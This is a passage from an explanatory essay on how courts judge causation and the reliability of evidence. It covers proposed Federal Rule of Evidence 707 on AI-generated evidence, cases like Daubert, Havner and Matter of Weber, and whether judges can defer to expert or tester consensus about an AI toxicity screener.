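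However, the formula gives an average, which may not apply to a particular claimant. Suppose the drug with a relative risk of 1.5 harms only the one person in ten who carries a certain gene. For the overall rate to be 15 injuries per 10,000 users, carriers who take the drug must be injured at a rate of 60 per 10,000, six times the usual rate. Ten of those 60 injuries would have happened anyway and the drug causes the other 50, so the chance that it caused a carrier's injury is 83%. For injured users without the gene, the chance is zero. A court that looked only at the average of one in three would be wrong about both groups. The formula also misses people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the drug.

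In another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court therefore required claimants to show more than a doubled risk. They also had to show that they resembled the people in the studies, for example in the dose and timing of the drug, and to rule out other plausible causes. Doctors often rule out other causes by eliminating the known ones. But this can't show that a drug caused an injury unless there is already good reason to think the drug can cause that kind of injury. Many birth defects have no known cause, so eliminating all the known causes may leave only an unknown one.

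Courts have sometimes accepted expert testimony without statistical proof. In *Ferebee v. Chevron* (1984), a farm worker developed a fatal lung disease after years of contact with the weedkiller paraquat. Two lung specialists blamed the paraquat after examining him, running tests and consulting the medical literature. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturer, although no large study had established that this kind of exposure caused the disease. The court didn't think victims should have to wait until enough people had been injured to produce a statistically significant result.

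Good odds aren't always enough to win a case, either. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman off the road at night, and she could show only that the defendant was the one company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the odds alone didn't prove whose bus it was.

The toxicity flag leaves the same gap, because the AI's 64% success rate applies to flagged compounds as a group. Even if a laboratory confirmed that the compound damages the liver, a patient suing over liver failure would have to show that it damaged their own liver.

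### When the witness is a machine

Judges already apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on AI. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, collected several such cases in an April 2026 memorandum to the committee. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The court got a different figure each time it gave Copilot the same request, and it didn't trust the expert's calculations.

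In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, an expert used two software tools to value patents. He couldn't explain how the first arrived at its scores, and the judge rejected it. The judge also rejected the second, which the expert did understand. His explanation helped the judge see that he had given equal weight to all the factors it used, including the number of inventors named on a patent, and the judge doubted that this number had much to do with a patent's value.

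Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman suspected that somebody was stealing her mail. She tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed one to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. The defendant objected that she couldn't explain how the device worked, but an appeals court found her evidence sufficient under the much lower standard for showing that a process gives accurate results. The court may well have been right to trust a device as familiar as an AirTag, but one successful trial is very weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

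Capra thinks more cases like this will follow if no reliability rule covers the output of machine learning. A police officer could report a match from facial recognition software, for example, while knowing only which button to press. The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707, published it for comment in August 2025, and revised it in May 2026:

| | Version published in August 2025 | Revision of May 2026 |
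|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence, offered without an expert, that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of "artificial intelligence" |
| What the party offering it must show | That it meets Rule 702's four requirements | The same four requirements, written out in full |
| Whether an expert must explain the system to the judge | Not stated in the rule | "Ordinarily" yes, but other proof may be enough "in exceptional circumstances" |
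| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |
| Exceptions | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court can accept without proof |

The committee's draft note to the revised rule addresses tacit skill almost directly. Under it, if nobody can explain how an AI reached its result, a judge should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. The party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert describe how the AI was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Judges should also consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the AI in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

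Measured results could therefore substitute for an account of an AI's reasoning, which the note from 2000 doesn't clearly allow for a person. PCAST wanted something close to this for fingerprint examiners. In remarks quoted in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, had already pointed out that there may be no witness who can explain how a machine learns. "This doesn't mean it's not reliable," he said, but it would be hard to examine in the traditional way.

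Capra's memorandum also quotes the legal scholars Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who favour accepting tests in place of explanations. They borrow a question from two AI researchers, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has flown safely 100 times but comes with no explanation. Most people would choose the second, though by the rule of three, 100 safe flights still allow a failure rate of up to 3%. Feigenson and Carney add that nobody appears to have published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

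### Why Rule 707 stalled

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, reasoning that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

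Among the rule's opponents, the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, approved of the goal but warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. A rule that sets conditions for using AI without an expert can seem to encourage that use. In response, the committee revised the rule to normally require an expert.

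Another objection, raised in testimony in a January hearing packet (U.S. Courts, 2026), was that the rule borrowed the vocabulary of human experts, and judges shouldn't have to translate it into that of models and algorithms. The committee kept Rule 702's requirements because an AI's output would otherwise face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence in front of a jury, once it has been admitted, without an expert to cross-examine. The committee shares this concern. In its draft note, it says that opponents could show that the AI had contradicted itself, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. But a consistent AI can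 still be wrong, and jurors who hear the warning still won't know how often AI is wrong.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send either version forward. It planned to have technical experts and lawyers examine the revision at its autumn meeting, and to help it decide whether it needed a rule at all. The committee scheduled that meeting for 15 October in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). The federal judiciary's September report lists Rule 707 only as a matter under "continued consideration" (U.S. Courts, 2026).

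A rule looks unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, and Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces his summary of it. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the ban to AI output, so a police officer couldn't testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The ban would have exceptions, as it does for people, and Bellin thinks the existing ones suit AI surprisingly well. Some would need rethinking, such as the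 one for certain remarks made in shock. Courts admit these because the speaker had no time to invent a lie, and that reason doesn't apply to AI.

### Can judges apply these tests?

All these rules depend on judges being able to recognize a reliable method. Chief Justice William Rehnquist doubted this in his partial dissent in *Daubert*. He agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but thought the Court should have stopped there. The majority had mentioned that a scientific theory should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong. Rehnquist wrote that he was at a loss to know what this meant and suspected some other judges would be too. He didn't believe Rule 702 required judges to become "amateur scientists."

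A survey of 400 state trial judges, which Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published in 2001, supports him. Nearly all the judges thought they should screen expert evidence, but only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. They did almost as badly on falsifiability. Most did understand peer review and general acceptance, the two factors that rely on the opinions of other experts. The survey is old, and a judge in a real case has lawyers to explain the terms. But to evaluate an AI that can't explain itself, a judge would most need to understand error rates.

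In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that judges and jurors should decide what the relevant expert community believes and defer to it, instead of deciding the scientific question themselves. He thinks they lack the knowledge to decide whether a drug causes birth defects, and that hearing from rival experts for a few days doesn't change this. His rule goes further than *Frye*, under which a judge asks whether experts accept a method, but jurors can still reject the testimony. Under Cheng's rule, jurors who found a consensus that Bendectin was safe would have to accept it.

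Cheng's proposal relies on agreement from other experts, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. That agreement means little if the experts copied one another or all earn their living from the method. Firearms examiners trust their comparisons, while many statisticians don't, so a court's ruling on their evidence could depend on which community it consulted. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance among astrologers wouldn't make astrology reliable. Still, a layperson can probably choose between communities more easily than between two statistical analyses of birth defects.

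Consensus is also more likely on general causation than on specific causation. Toxicologists may agree about whether a drug can damage the liver, but most will never have studied whether it damaged the liver of the patient who is suing.

### Whose consensus, for an AI?

Cheng's rule is hardest to apply to an AI with a skill that no person shares. If the screening AI flags a compound that toxicologists consider safe, a court that defers to the toxicologists ignores the AI when it might have detected something they missed. The toxicologists may also be right, but the court can't determine that from their agreement, because they lack the AI's skill.

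The engineers who built the AI know how they trained it but have no special knowledge of livers. Other AIs may have the skill, and a court could count how many flag the compound. But if nine AIs learned from the same records, they may provide little more evidence than two independent opinions.

The most useful community may be the people who test such systems. They could agree on the AI's error rates without knowing why a compound is toxic, and a court could defer to them on those rates. The court would still have to decide whether a particular compound is toxic. For that, it would need the base rate and some reason to think that the compound resembled those in the tests. If the compound was unlike anything with known effects, the testers would have no relevant results to agree on.
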